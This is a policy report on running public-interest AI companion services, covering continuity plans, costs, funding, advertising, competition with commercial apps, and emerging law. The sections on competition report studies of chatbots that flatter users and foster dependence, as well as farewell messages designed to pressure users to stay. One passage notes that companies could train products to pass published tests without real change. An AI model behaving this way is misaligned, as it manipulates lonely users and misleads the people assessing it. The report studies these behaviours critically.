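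TTAM's commitments address several of the objections to the first terms offered to Smirks and Pangs, especially on deletion and resale. But the buyer's non-profit status alone did not produce them. A court can impose the same conditions on a commercial buyer, and without them a non-profit could do almost as much harm as a commercial buyer. The person who had led the company for most of its history also controlled the non-profit, so customers who distrusted the old management had little reason to feel relieved.

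The customers never voted on the sale. They could delete their data, but only if they heard about the sale and acted in time. A companion's users would face a harder choice, because deleting their data would also mean losing the companion. In both bankruptcies, state attorneys general applied most of the pressure for better terms, and they got involved because millions of people were affected. They are unlikely to intervene when a charity with 900 users runs out of money, so the charity has to write the protections into its rules while it is still solvent.

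### Replika's change of behaviour in 2023

Users can lose a companion even when the service is neither sold nor closed. In early February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data because it saw risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Within days, users in many countries could no longer engage in erotic role-play with their companions. Some had paid for a year's subscription partly for that feature. Users described partners who had suddenly turned cold, and moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide helplines.

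In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that users often felt the update had replaced their companion with a different one. Those who felt this way mourned more and thought less of the "new" version. The app had kept the companion's name, face and memories, so keeping a user's data safe is not enough to preserve what the user values.

In late March, Luka let people who had joined before February switch back to the older version. This helped many of them, but only after weeks of distress. It also showed that the company could have offered the choice from the start, though that would not have been right for everyone. The Italian authority had good reason to worry about children, and a company should not keep a dangerous feature just because adults are attached to it. Luka could have checked ages first, told adults what was coming and given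 them a few weeks to prepare.

A complete closure can cause grief as well. For *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024), Jaime Banks interviewed users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed at short notice in September 2023. Some took the closure calmly, while others compared it to the death of someone they loved. Several tried to recreate their companion on another service. A public operator can make that much easier if it prepares in advance.

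### A continuity plan

The operator should write its continuity plan before the first user joins, publish a one-page version, and include these items.

1. The events that trigger it. Closure and sale are the obvious ones, but the plan should also cover the loss of a main funder, a new operator, the withdrawal of a model, and any change to the persona that users are likely to notice.

2. Notice. Users should get at least 90 days' warning of closure or sale and 30 days' warning of a major change to the companion. The operator should write to them and telephone those who do not reply, because a message in the app will not reach someone who has stopped using it. An urgent safety fix can go ahead at once, with an explanation within a few days.

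3. Money to close properly. The operator should set aside enough to run the service through the notice period and for another month of exports and deletion, which makes four months' running costs. An independent trustee should hold the money. If it sits in the operator's ordinary account, creditors may get it first.

4. A successor. Another organisation should agree in advance to take over, under the same duties to users and the same limits on what it can do with their data. The operator should check every year that the successor is still willing and able, since a promise from a charity that has itself closed is worthless.

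5. Each user's choice. People should decide whether their conversations go to the successor, and silence should not count as agreement. This rule could cost an isolated person her companion because she missed a letter, so staff should ring anyone who has used it in the past three months. If she still does not answer, the operator can keep her data locked for six months in case she returns, and then delete it.

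6. A copy that works elsewhere. Users should be able to download their conversations, the companion's memories and persona instructions, and the name and exact version of the model. The stored memories of a companion like Lita would fit on a few printed pages. With an open-weight model, somebody could then rebuild nearly the same companion on another machine. The operator should try this once a year with a test account, because an export that nobody has ever opened may turn out to be useless.

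7. Software that others can run. The operator should deposit the code and instructions with an independent body that will release them if the service closes. Families with a Moxie robot had OpenMoxie only because some of the maker's engineers wrote it during the collapse. Most isolated older people would still need a volunteer to set it up.

8. The old version after a major change. Where it is safe, users should be able to keep the previous model and persona for at least six months and switch between the two. If the operator has to remove something for safety reasons, it should explain the reason in plain words and say which parts of the companion will stay the same.

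9. Deletion. The plan should give a date by which the operator and all its suppliers will delete the conversations, including backups, and an auditor should check that they have. The simplest way to avoid Character.AI's problem with trained models is never to train on users' conversations. An operator that does so with consent should keep those models separate, so that it can destroy them without shutting down everything else.

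10. People to talk to. Staff should know which users have almost nobody else and arrange for someone to phone or visit them before the last day and again in the following weeks. The companion can help with the ending by talking over what the user would like to remember and whom they might call. It must not plead with them, or claim that it will suffer.

11. Somebody responsible. One named member of staff should keep the plan up to date and rehearse it every year with a small group of users. A board member from outside the management should have the power to start it, because managers who are trying to save a service will usually want to wait another month for the next grant.

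## What it costs and who pays

A charity needs to know what a companion AI costs to run before it applies for a grant. Few operators publish their accounts. The fullest figures come from Character.AI, whose chief executive, Colin Adams, had to describe its finances under oath when the company filed for bankruptcy.

### Character.AI's accounts

Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays 404 Media's reporting of the declaration. From January to August 2026, it spent about $7 million a month on computing ($56.1 million in total) and about $2.5 million a month on salaries and benefits ($19.7 million in total).

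Character.AI's monthly computing bill roughly halved in two years. Adams credits cheaper processors and the company's switch from developing its own models to adapting open-weight ones. The company also ended open-ended chat for under-18s during this time, which presumably reduced use and may explain part of the saving.

Revenue never caught up. In August 2026 the company took $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising, Rijo reports. That total of $5.3 million was its highest ever, and it still lost $8 million to $9 million that month. (iMagazine's *Character.AI ogłasza upadłość. Miliony użytkowników nie wystarczyły, by opłacić rachunki za AI* (2026) places the subscription and total peaks in different periods, but the declaration, as Rijo quotes it, puts both in August.)

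Costs in August must therefore have been $13 million to $14 million. Computing and salaries, at their average for the year, account for $9.5 million of that. The other $4 million to $5 million presumably included legal and marketing costs. The company says that legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy but that its business was unsustainable even without them, according to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. The figures support this, since average monthly spending on computing and salaries alone exceeded the company's best month of revenue by about $4 million.

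Investors had covered Character.AI's losses for years. In 2025 its executives were discussing raising "a few hundred million dollars" more, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. A council has no investors to cover its losses, so it needs to know how much each user will cost before it opens a companion service.

Character.AI's computing cost of $7 million a month comes to about 58 cents for each of its roughly 12 million monthly users, while revenue in its best month was 44 cents per user. If all of them talked for the reported average of two hours every day, an hour of conversation would cost about one cent. Most monthly users probably don't open the app daily, but if only a quarter did, an hour would still cost only about four cents.

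### A text service for 100,000 people

At 58 cents each, computing for 100,000 monthly users would cost about $58,000 a month, or $700,000 a year. A public service could spend less, since its users would probably talk for much less than two hours a day. But it would have less bargaining power with suppliers and would pay for processors that sit idle at quiet times.

The other costs depend mainly on how many people the operator employs. The table assumes a US operator that pays $160,000 a year for a developer and $90,000 for a support worker, including employer's costs, and gets 1,600 working hours a year from each after leave and training. A buyer should substitute local figures.

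| Item | Basis | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 58 cents per user per month | $0.7 million |
| Developers and testers | 8 people | $1.3 million |
| Safety review and response | 2 people on duty day and night, which takes 11 staff | $1.0 million |
| Referral to human help and company | 3 hours of a worker's time for each of 5,000 users, which takes 10 staff | $0.9 million |
| Management, evaluation, audit and insurance | A rough allowance | $0.8 million |
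| Total | | $4.7 million |

The public service would cost $47 per user per year, or about $4 a month. Developers, safety staff and referral workers would together cost $3.2 million, more than four times as much as computing. At Character.AI, computing cost nearly three times as much as salaries, because the company spent only about $2.50 a year on staff for each user, compared with $32 for the public service.

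Safety staffing is the least certain cost. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a companion with 100,000 weekly users would have about 150 cases a week. If each took an hour, two people on duty could handle them and still have time for false alarms. But Therabot's researchers stepped in over safety 15 times among 106 people during an eight-week trial. At that rate, the public service would have about 92,000 cases a year and need 58 safety staff, bringing its total cost to $8.9 million. Therabot's users were ill, so the lower figure is the better guess for the general public. A service that seeks out isolated or depressed people should budget for an amount in between.

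Referral could also cost more. Three hours is enough for staff to find a user a walking group or a counsellor and phone a few times to ask how it went. If staff instead phoned the same 5,000 people for ten minutes every week, the operator would need 28 callers, each spending 30 hours a week on the phone, at a cost of $2.5 million. Volunteers could do much of this for less, though they would need training and organising.

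The estimate leaves out the cost of building the first version and persuading 100,000 people to try it. It also leaves out speech, which many older people would need and which would add telephone and computing costs. The operator should also set aside a further one-time reserve of $1.6 million to cover four months' running costs for an orderly closure.

Small services cost much more per person. At Character.AI's rate, the computing for 3,000 users would cost $1,750 a month. But even a small charity needs a spare processor in case one fails, and renting two around the clock at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost about $4,400 a month. Staffing is a larger problem, because keeping two people on duty at all hours costs $10 per user per year in a service for 100,000 people and $330 in a service for 3,000. Small operators should therefore share overnight cover or pay an existing crisis line to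 provide it.

Eliminating all computing would save less than a fifth of the $4.7 million, so a cut of that size would have to come largely from staff, most of whom are there for safety and referral. The funder should therefore specify minimum staffing in the grant. There is less reason to worry that a public operator will ration conversation to save money, as some users complained Character.AI did, because halving everybody's use would save at most $350,000 a year.

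### What a robot costs

ElliQ costs far more per person. Its subscription starts at $40 a month, plus a $250 initiation fee (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Forget Gen Z*). At those prices, each robot would cost $730 in the first year and $480 in each later year, so 900 robots would cost $657,000 in the first year and $432,000 in the second.

Other published prices differ. FOX 5 NY's *How robots help older New Yorkers fight social isolation* listed $30 a month for people who paid annually when the New York programme began, which brings the first-year total to $610. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* lists $60 a month, which brings it to $970. At these prices, 900 robots could cost between $549,000 and $873,000 in the first year. The fee covers delivery, installation help and four sessions with a wellness coach. But the customer never owns the robot, which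 stops working and goes back to the company if the subscription ends.

New York's budget for fiscal year 2023 included $2.9 million for programmes against isolation, with $700,000 for ElliQ and $350,000 for robotic pets. WAMC puts the cost of ElliQ's two-year rollout at $1.4 million. At $40 a month, 900 robots would have cost about $1.1 million over two years. The $300,000 difference may have bought extra support or features that private customers don't get, and a county negotiating its own contract should ask what it covered. Only about 750 robots were in people's homes by March 2026, so $700,000 a year works out at $933 for each.

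None of these figures includes the county's own work. If a case manager spends six hours per client on screening, installation and follow-up, at the same $90,000 a year, that adds about $340 per client, or $304,000 for 900 clients, which is nearly half the list price.

The gap between $47 per user for the text service and $730 for ElliQ exaggerates the text service's value, because many of ElliQ's users would struggle to type to a chatbot, and someone who tries a text companion twice a month counts as a user in the $47. It is fairer to compare ElliQ with telephone calls to the same older people. A caller who rings 180 people for ten minutes each a week costs about $500 a year per person, plus holiday cover. Calling two to five times a week, as in the programme that De Freitas and colleagues cite, costs $1,000 to $2,500. So a county that can afford an ElliQ for someone can afford to have a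 person ring them every week instead.

### Where the money could come from

Whoever pays for a companion also influences it. The safest payment is a fixed sum that does not change with how long people talk.

| Source | Stability | Independence | Incentive for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Fair, if the grant runs for several years | Weak unless a separate body runs the service | To keep politicians happy |
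| Health or social-care budget | Fair | Fair | To show a benefit, or to sign people up if payment is per head |
| Licence fee | Good between settlements | Fairly good | To reach as many households as possible |
| Levy on commercial companions | Poor, because sales can fall quickly | Good if an independent fund shares it out | To protect the market that pays the levy |
| Philanthropy | Poor after the first few years | Depends on the donor | To produce results that suit the donor |
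| Subscriptions | Fair | Good | To stop people cancelling |
| Membership | Fair | Good | To please the most active members |

**General taxation** can support a small programme for years, as it has with ElliQ in New York. A $700,000 budget line attracts little opposition, but few people defend it when a government wants to save money. A five-year grant would give the operator time to plan and would usually outlast an election.

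**Health budgets** are larger, and supporters of companions often argue that treating loneliness saves money elsewhere. HomeCare cites an estimate by AARP's Public Policy Institute that social isolation adds $6.7 billion a year to the cost of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Greg Olsen, who runs New York's Office for the Aging, similarly told WAMC that ElliQ is cost-effective.

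That argument is incomplete. The institute's study put the extra cost at about $1,600 a year for each isolated person. A $730 robot would have to cut that by almost half to pay for itself in its first year, and nobody has shown that it cuts it at all. Isolation also means having few contacts, which is different from feeling lonely. A robot could ease someone's loneliness without increasing their contact with other people, and whatever makes isolated people expensive to treat might remain. Finally, New York pays for the robots, while most of any saving would go to the federal government. A health service that pays for both the companion and hospital care would have a better reason to invest, and could test the claim by comparing the medical bills of people who have the companion with those of people on the waiting list.

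Some health payment rules would also suit companion AI badly. For years, Medicare paid for home monitoring devices only in months when the device sent readings on at least 16 days. That makes sense for blood pressure, but a similar rule for companion AI would reward the operator for keeping people talking every other day.

**A licence fee** makes a broadcaster less dependent on the annual budget, but the British government still sets the fee, and froze it from 2022 to 2024. A service for 100,000 people would cost each of Britain's roughly 24 million television licence-holders about 20 cents a year. Because the charge is flat, poor households would pay as much as rich ones. A broadcaster that has to justify the fee to everyone who pays it will also want large audiences, whereas the people who most need a companion may be few and hard to reach.

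**A levy** would make commercial companion companies pay for an alternative to their products. Companion apps earned $150 million in mobile revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). That figure excludes web purchases and general chatbots such as ChatGPT. At that pace, the apps would earn $600 million a year, and a 1% levy would raise $6 million, enough for the text service. A single country could tax only its own share of those sales, so one that accounted for a tenth of them would need a rate of about 8% to fund the same service.

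Britain's gambling levy is a precedent. Since April 2025, betting companies have had to put between 0.1% and 1.1% of their takings, after paying out winnings, towards research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm. Before that they gave voluntarily, and critics complained that the industry had too much influence over who received the money.

If a levy on commercial companion apps funded a public companion, the public companion would lose income as it won users from those apps. Its managers might come to regret any law that made the apps less addictive. An independent fund could prevent much of this by collecting the levy, building a reserve and awarding fixed five-year grants. The government could also base the levy on hours of use instead of sales. That would make it expensive for companies to keep people talking, but they would have to open their usage records to auditors.

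**Philanthropy** is well suited to funding trials, because a foundation can take a risk of failure that few councils could defend to taxpayers. It is much less suitable for a service that somebody may rely on for ten years, because foundations change their priorities and many prefer new projects to old ones. If a foundation pays for the trial, a public funder should agree beforehand what result would lead it to take over the running costs.

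**Subscriptions** would limit politicians' influence over the service, but they raise too little unless most users pay. Character.AI's subscription revenue in August equates to about 280,000 people paying $9.99 a month, or 2.3% of its users. If 5% of the public service's users subscribed, each would have to pay $940 a year to cover the full $4.7 million. Charging every user $4 a month would also cover it, but it would drive away some of the poorest users and give the operator a reason to make leaving difficult.

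**Members**, unlike subscribers, pay to support and help govern the service, whether or not they use it. At $5 a month, the lowest price at the Inference Cooperative, the text service would need about 78,000 members. That is unrealistic, but 2,000 members would bring in $120,000 a year, which might pay for the independent auditor. It would also help to have someone other than the operator's main funder pay the auditor.

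For a council, the best combination is probably a foundation grant for the first trial, followed by a fixed five-year grant from the social-care budget. Social-care managers already pay for visits and calls, so they can compare the companion with those. The grant should pay for capacity for an agreed number of people, with no bonus for messages or active days. A national service could add money from a levy once an independent fund exists to distribute it.

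### The case against advertising

Advertising was Character.AI's fastest-growing source of income, rising from about $0.5 million a month in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026. Rijo notes that users spent two hours a day on the app, which made it attractive to advertisers. A public operator short of money may be tempted to sell advertising too.

The legal argument against advertising through a companion starts from users' trust in it. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids "undue influence", which means exploiting power over a consumer to apply pressure that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Courts must also consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the person's judgement. If a widow tells her companion that her husband died last month and that she cannot face the evenings alone, and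 it recommends a cruise because the cruise line has paid, it is using her grief and trust to sell her something. Balkin's duty of loyalty would rule this out more directly.

Data protection law adds a second obstacle. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company would normally need a person's explicit consent to use information about their health, religion or sex life for advertising. Intimate conversation is full of such information. An operator could try to filter it out, but might not be able to tell whether "I slept badly again" is small talk or a symptom of depression.

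Labels are a much weaker safeguard when the companion itself recommends a product than when a banner unrelated to the conversation appears beside the chat. Companies would reply that newspapers carry advertising too, and that readers can tell a marked advertisement from an article. That is a fair defence of the banner, but a user who hears a recommendation from her companion has been getting honest advice from the same voice for months. She may know from the label that somebody paid for the recommendation and still believe that her companion would not suggest something bad for her. On a telephone or a talking robot, she may not notice the label at all.

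In the United States, a law banning all such advertising would face a constitutional challenge. Governments there may restrict truthful advertising for lawful products only if the restriction directly serves a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. A ban limited to paid recommendations in the companion's replies and advertisements chosen using conversations would be more likely to survive that challenge. How judges would apply the American or European rules to companions is uncertain.

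A public operator can refuse advertising in its founding document without waiting for the courts. The objection to plain banners, even for a product like shoes, is that they would give the operator an incentive to keep lonely people online, since it would earn more the longer they stayed.

Advertising would not earn much, either. Character.AI's advertising brought in about 21 cents per user in August. At that rate, 100,000 users would bring in about $250,000 a year, or about 5% of the text service's costs, and people who talked for ten minutes instead of two hours would see far fewer advertisements. The rule should also cover payments that are not labelled as advertising. For example, a home-care company might offer to sponsor the service in return for appearing first when the companion suggests where to get help.

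## Whether it could compete with engagement-optimised products

A public operator that refuses to run advertising or to pressure users to stay when they say goodbye gives up methods that its commercial rivals use to earn money and keep people talking. Whether it can still compete depends on its goal. It could try to win most users, serve people whom companies serve badly, or set a standard by which people judge every AI companion. It could fail completely at one of these and still do well at another.

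### Winning most users

A public companion is very unlikely to win most users, partly because people like chatbots that take their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which an online forum had judged them in the wrong, and read a reply that supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

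Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones. They also trusted the flattering chatbot 6% to 9% more and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher. Yet it made them more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. A friendly tone made little difference to these results, so a public operator probably cannot make up for disagreeing with users by sounding warm.

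These figures overstate the problem for a public companion, because the other chatbot disapproved of whatever the user had done. Few people would choose to confide in such a chatbot, and a sensible companion would neither always approve nor always disapprove. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels, and choose which to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the flattering one, when a third would be expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

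The remaining 45% preferred one of the other two. In a separate three-week trial by the same team, people also came to feel slightly more understood by the neutral chatbot, although it remembered nothing between conversations. Those who used the flattering version ended up slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A public operator might do better with a companion that first shows it has understood the problem and then disagrees where it should, though none of these experiments tested that combination.

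Participants in the experiment tried all three chatbots before choosing, but most people never make such a comparison. Vecchione and colleagues invited users of both specialised and general chatbots to join their study of emotional support, and all 18 participants used general ones. Someone who asks ChatGPT to improve a job application and ends up talking about her divorce never went looking for a companion, so she will not come across a public one. OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and they already have it open when a conversation becomes personal. A public general assistant would be better placed to reach these users than a public companion, which is one reason to watch how people use South Korea's AI for All.

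Romance is another difficulty. Goutbeek cites a US survey in which up to 19% of high school students said that they or a friend had used AI as a romantic partner. Counting friends inflates the figure, since several students may have had the same person in mind, but the demand clearly exists. A public body should refuse minors any romance with the companion, and few councils would want to defend paying for adults' erotic role-play. Refusing all romance would be stricter than public bodies usually are, though, since libraries lend love stories. An operator could let adults write a romance with the companion but not let the companion tell them that it loves them, although this would lose the users who want to hear that.

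Finally, people may not use a free, well-meant service. UPchieve, a US non-profit that tutors students from lower-income communities online, let them choose between a human tutor and an AI one. Nonprofit Quarterly reported in May 2026 that only 20% chose the AI, and that they rarely went back to it. Students disliked the AI tutor's "overwhelmingly positive" manner. When a tutor was much more cheerful than the student, the student's mood tended to fall during the session. This suggests that relentless cheerfulness does not make a chatbot appealing in the way that agreeing with people does.

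Another AI tutor also saw little use. In a Stanford study, students averaged about two minutes a week on it, according to LA School Report. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) reports that sessions lasted about 13 minutes after school and 26 in class, so the weekly average works out to about one session every 7 to 13 weeks. Adding a human tutor did not make students more likely to log on.

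Tutoring is a discouraging but imperfect comparison for companion AI. Schoolwork is a chore, and UPchieve's students could talk to a person instead, an option many lonely people don't have. Most ElliQ users kept talking to it for months. Even so, an operator should pay for recruitment and test demand with a few hundred people before it builds a service for 100,000.

Even if people did come, winning most of them would be expensive. For 10 million users, the computing, safety staff and referral workers in the earlier estimate would cost about $260 million a year, not counting developers or managers. A government might pay that for a service proven to reduce loneliness, but no companion has been proven to do so.

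### Serving people whom companies serve badly

Public-interest companions have much better prospects among people who would never look for an app. A company has to advertise to find an 85-year-old who lives alone, whereas the council may already have her address and a caseworker who visits. The caseworker can show her how the companion works and notice if it does not suit her. Lions Befrienders did not have to compete with Character.AI for NANA's users, because it already had tablets in their homes.

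Companies also have little reason to serve people who speak a minority language, cannot pay or need a lot of help from staff. SameSame, the non-profit for young LGBTQI+ people in southern Africa, tested whether it could offer such people something large companies did not. After ChatGPT appeared, SameSame's co-founder Jonathan McKay expected users to prefer it to the organisation's simpler chatbot, and thought SameSame might no longer have a reason to exist. In workshops, users did find ChatGPT and Meta's AI more pleasant to use, but they rated SameSame's service higher for trustworthiness and local relevance, McKay told Nonprofit Quarterly.

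The result is plausible, although the article gives no scores and people may be generous to a charity at its own workshop. A young gay man in Zimbabwe may care more about whether a chatbot knows which clinic is safe than about how fluently it writes.

Some of this advantage will not last. Commercial models are becoming available in more languages, and people can already phone some of them. Local staff are harder to copy. A general assistant can suggest a lunch club, but it cannot send someone to take a nervous new member there.

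An operator with this goal should measure the share of a particular group that it reaches. For example, a county with 2,000 housebound clients could count how many use the companion after six months and how many of those had nobody else to talk to that day. Reaching 300 such people could justify the service, even though a commercial investor would consider that number too small.

A public operator may also be able to serve people whose commercial companion apps shut down. Character.AI's losses led it to seek a buyer, and smaller apps have closed with little warning. The operator could help displaced users only if it were already running when their app closed. It would also need a way to import the old companion's persona and memories, and staff who know how to talk to people grieving its loss.

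### What the GPT-4o protests showed

People can also lose a companion while the company behind it is thriving. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it within days for paying users. In January 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT permanently, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, that could still have been several hundred thousand people. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model (Small, 2026, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*).

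*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, while 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. The lack of choice caused particular anger and led people to talk about their rights. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence of what upset the protesters than of how many users felt the same.

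In a larger study of both protests, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and used a language model to sort them by topic. Among posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% called for access to GPT-4o. Only 3.5% called for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently, such as an open-weight release. Of all the posts clear enough to classify, 2.3% were mainly about alternatives.

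The last figure probably understates interest in alternatives. Wu searched for posts tagged "keep4o", and people who had happily moved to another service had no reason to use that tag. The sorting of the posts has also been only partly checked. But the protesters clearly wanted OpenAI to bring back a particular model, which a public body could not have given them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions before the final withdrawal.

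People can therefore resent a company without wanting a public companion. A public operator can offer the continuity these users wanted by keeping an open-weight model for years, but that promise will mean most to people who are not already attached to something else. The operator might also have to break it. Small notes that several wrongful-death lawsuits mention GPT-4o, and if a public operator found that its own model was dangerous, it might have to withdraw the model from people who loved it and would be just as angry.

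### What Wikipedia, Signal and public broadcasters show

Supporters of public alternatives often point to non-commercial services that have succeeded elsewhere. The most encouraging example is Wikipedia, which became one of the world's most visited websites without advertising and outlasted Microsoft's encyclopedia, Encarta, which closed in 2009.

Wikipedia's volunteers write an article once and millions can read it, so an extra reader costs almost nothing. A companion has to produce a new conversation for each person, which takes computing and sometimes staff time, and nobody else can use the result. Search engines also sent Wikipedia a huge number of readers. Nothing comparable sends lonely people to a public companion, although doctors and social workers could refer some.

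Signal, a private messaging app run by a non-profit, has far fewer users than WhatsApp, which has about three billion. But WhatsApp adopted Signal's encryption method and by 2016 was using it for all its users' messages, so Signal's work protects billions of people who have never installed it. A public companion with 20,000 users could have a similar influence if companies copied its design.

Companies would have less reason to copy a public companion than WhatsApp had to adopt Signal's encryption. Encryption cost WhatsApp little revenue, whereas a company that copied a public companion's polite farewells would shorten its users' sessions. Experts can also examine an encryption method and largely agree on whether it is sound. Finding out whether a companion is good for people takes months and hundreds of participants, and the answer may differ between a student and a widower. Signal also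 had generous backing, including $50 million from a WhatsApp co-founder when its foundation began in 2018.

Public broadcasting shows that a publicly funded service can be popular. Most British adults use the BBC every week. However, the BBC had no television competitor in Britain until 1955, and by then it had an audience and a guaranteed income. In the United States, PBS began after the commercial networks and has always had a much smaller audience. A public companion, like PBS, would enter a market where commercial competitors were already established.

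PBS still had influence from that position. *Sesame Street*, its best-known programme, tested material on small children before broadcasting it and showed that a programme could teach them and hold their attention. Parents and critics could watch it and demand something as good from other channels. A companion's conversations are private and different for every user, so they cannot do the same with a companion. A public companion can set a standard only if somebody makes the differences between companions visible.

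### Making a standard matter

Goutbeek proposes independent testing of AI companions, modelled on Euro NCAP, the programme that crash-tests new cars in Europe and gives them star ratings. When Euro NCAP published its first results in 1997, manufacturers complained that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants, but a Volvo did so within months.

For companions, the testers could start with the 200 scripted goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues used, then measure how often each product endorses bad behaviour, how it responds to talk of suicide, and how long it takes to delete an account. They could repeat the tests after major updates. They should test a public companion in the same way, but its operator should not run the tests because it would be grading its competitors.

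Ratings would probably influence companion users less than car buyers. Most people can see why they should avoid a car that protects its driver poorly in a crash. But De Freitas and colleagues found that a manipulative "one more thing" message did not make people more inclined to leave an app, so a low score for how an app handles goodbyes may not either. Companies could also train their products to pass the published tests without changing anything else.

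The scores would matter more to organisations that choose on other people's behalf. A health service could refuse to recommend companions below a certain score, a council could require a minimum score in its contracts, and an app store could display each companion's score. If a public companion scored well, companies would find it harder to claim, as the car makers did, that nobody can meet the standard.

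### How the law changes the contest

A law can go further and forbid the tactics that give commercial companions an advantage. Most current laws do little of this.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on engagement tactics | Demands on a small public provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Small: break reminders for minors | A crisis procedure, annual reports from July 2027 and exposure to lawsuits |
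| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Small: regular reminders that the companion is not human | A crisis procedure and the reminders |
| China's rules on human-like AI | In force since July 2026 | Potentially large: the draft banned designing for dependence | Staff who can take over, and a safety assessment for larger services |
| US GUARD Act | A bill | Small for adults; would bar minors from companions | Age checks for every user |
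| EU Digital Fairness Act | Planned | Potentially large | Depends on the final text |

California's SB 243 requires operators to tell users they are talking to software if they might otherwise think it was a person. Operators must also have and publish a procedure for conversations about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. New York's law also requires a crisis procedure, and it requires operators to tell every user that they are talking to software at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that.

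Neither law restricts most of the features that keep people talking. Character.AI's average user spends 93 minutes a day in conversation according to Goutbeek, or about two hours according to the company, which is too little to trigger the three-hour reminder. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required operators to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that clause. Companies in both states can therefore still use daily rewards, relationship levels and farewell messages that pressure users to stay, unless these break some other law.

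A responsible public provider should already be doing nearly everything these laws require. New York's definition seems to fit ElliQ, since the robot remembers users, starts personal conversations and asks how they are. Legal risk is the heavier burden. Californians injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and New York can fine an operator up to $15,000 a day. Neither law exempts charities, so a small one would need insurance and a lawyer to check its procedures.

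China's rules address engagement more directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in December 2025, and the final measures took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft barred companies from making it a design goal to replace social contact or encourage dependence. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave. If regulators enforce rules like these, commercial companions will lose some of their advantage over public ones.

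The draft would also have raised a public provider's costs. It required a person to take over the conversation when a user clearly threatened suicide, so providers would have needed staff on duty at all hours, which small services can least afford. Most local services would have avoided the compulsory safety assessment, which applied from one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for under-18s and make operators verify every user's age. As introduced, it would also require a reminder every 30 minutes that the user is talking to AI. The bill would remove many of the youngest users from commercial companions, but it would not give a public companion a better chance of attracting adults.

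Age checks would be simple for a county whose caseworkers already know their clients, but much harder for a text service that lets people stay anonymous. Some older people have no current identity document or cannot photograph one, and people who are ashamed of being lonely may give up when a chatbot asks for one.

Congress has not passed the bill, and its members disagree about how much to demand of companies. In June 2026, the House of Representatives voted 267 to 117 for a package on children's online safety, but left out a duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, covering addictive design and chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Another Senate bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, responds to worries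 about children's emotional dependence on chatbots (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) gives its sponsors' case). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) reports that state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, and warns that a patchwork of rules would make compliance harder for AI companies. This could give a slight advantage to a county or local charity that serves only one state, because it would have one set of rules to follow while its national competitors would have many. It would lose that advantage if it depended on a supplier that left the state because the rules were too much trouble.

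**The EU's Digital Fairness Act** could change competition with engagement-optimised products the most, but it is the furthest from taking effect. In April 2026, Goutbeek expected the European Commission to propose it in the second half of the year. The European Parliament and member states would then have to agree on a text, which usually takes more than a year. Besides independent testing, Goutbeek wants the law to restrict advertising on AI used for emotional support and to create a duty of care with specific rules against harmful design. He argues that existing EU law has many of the right principles but is hard to enforce because the harm happens in private conversations.

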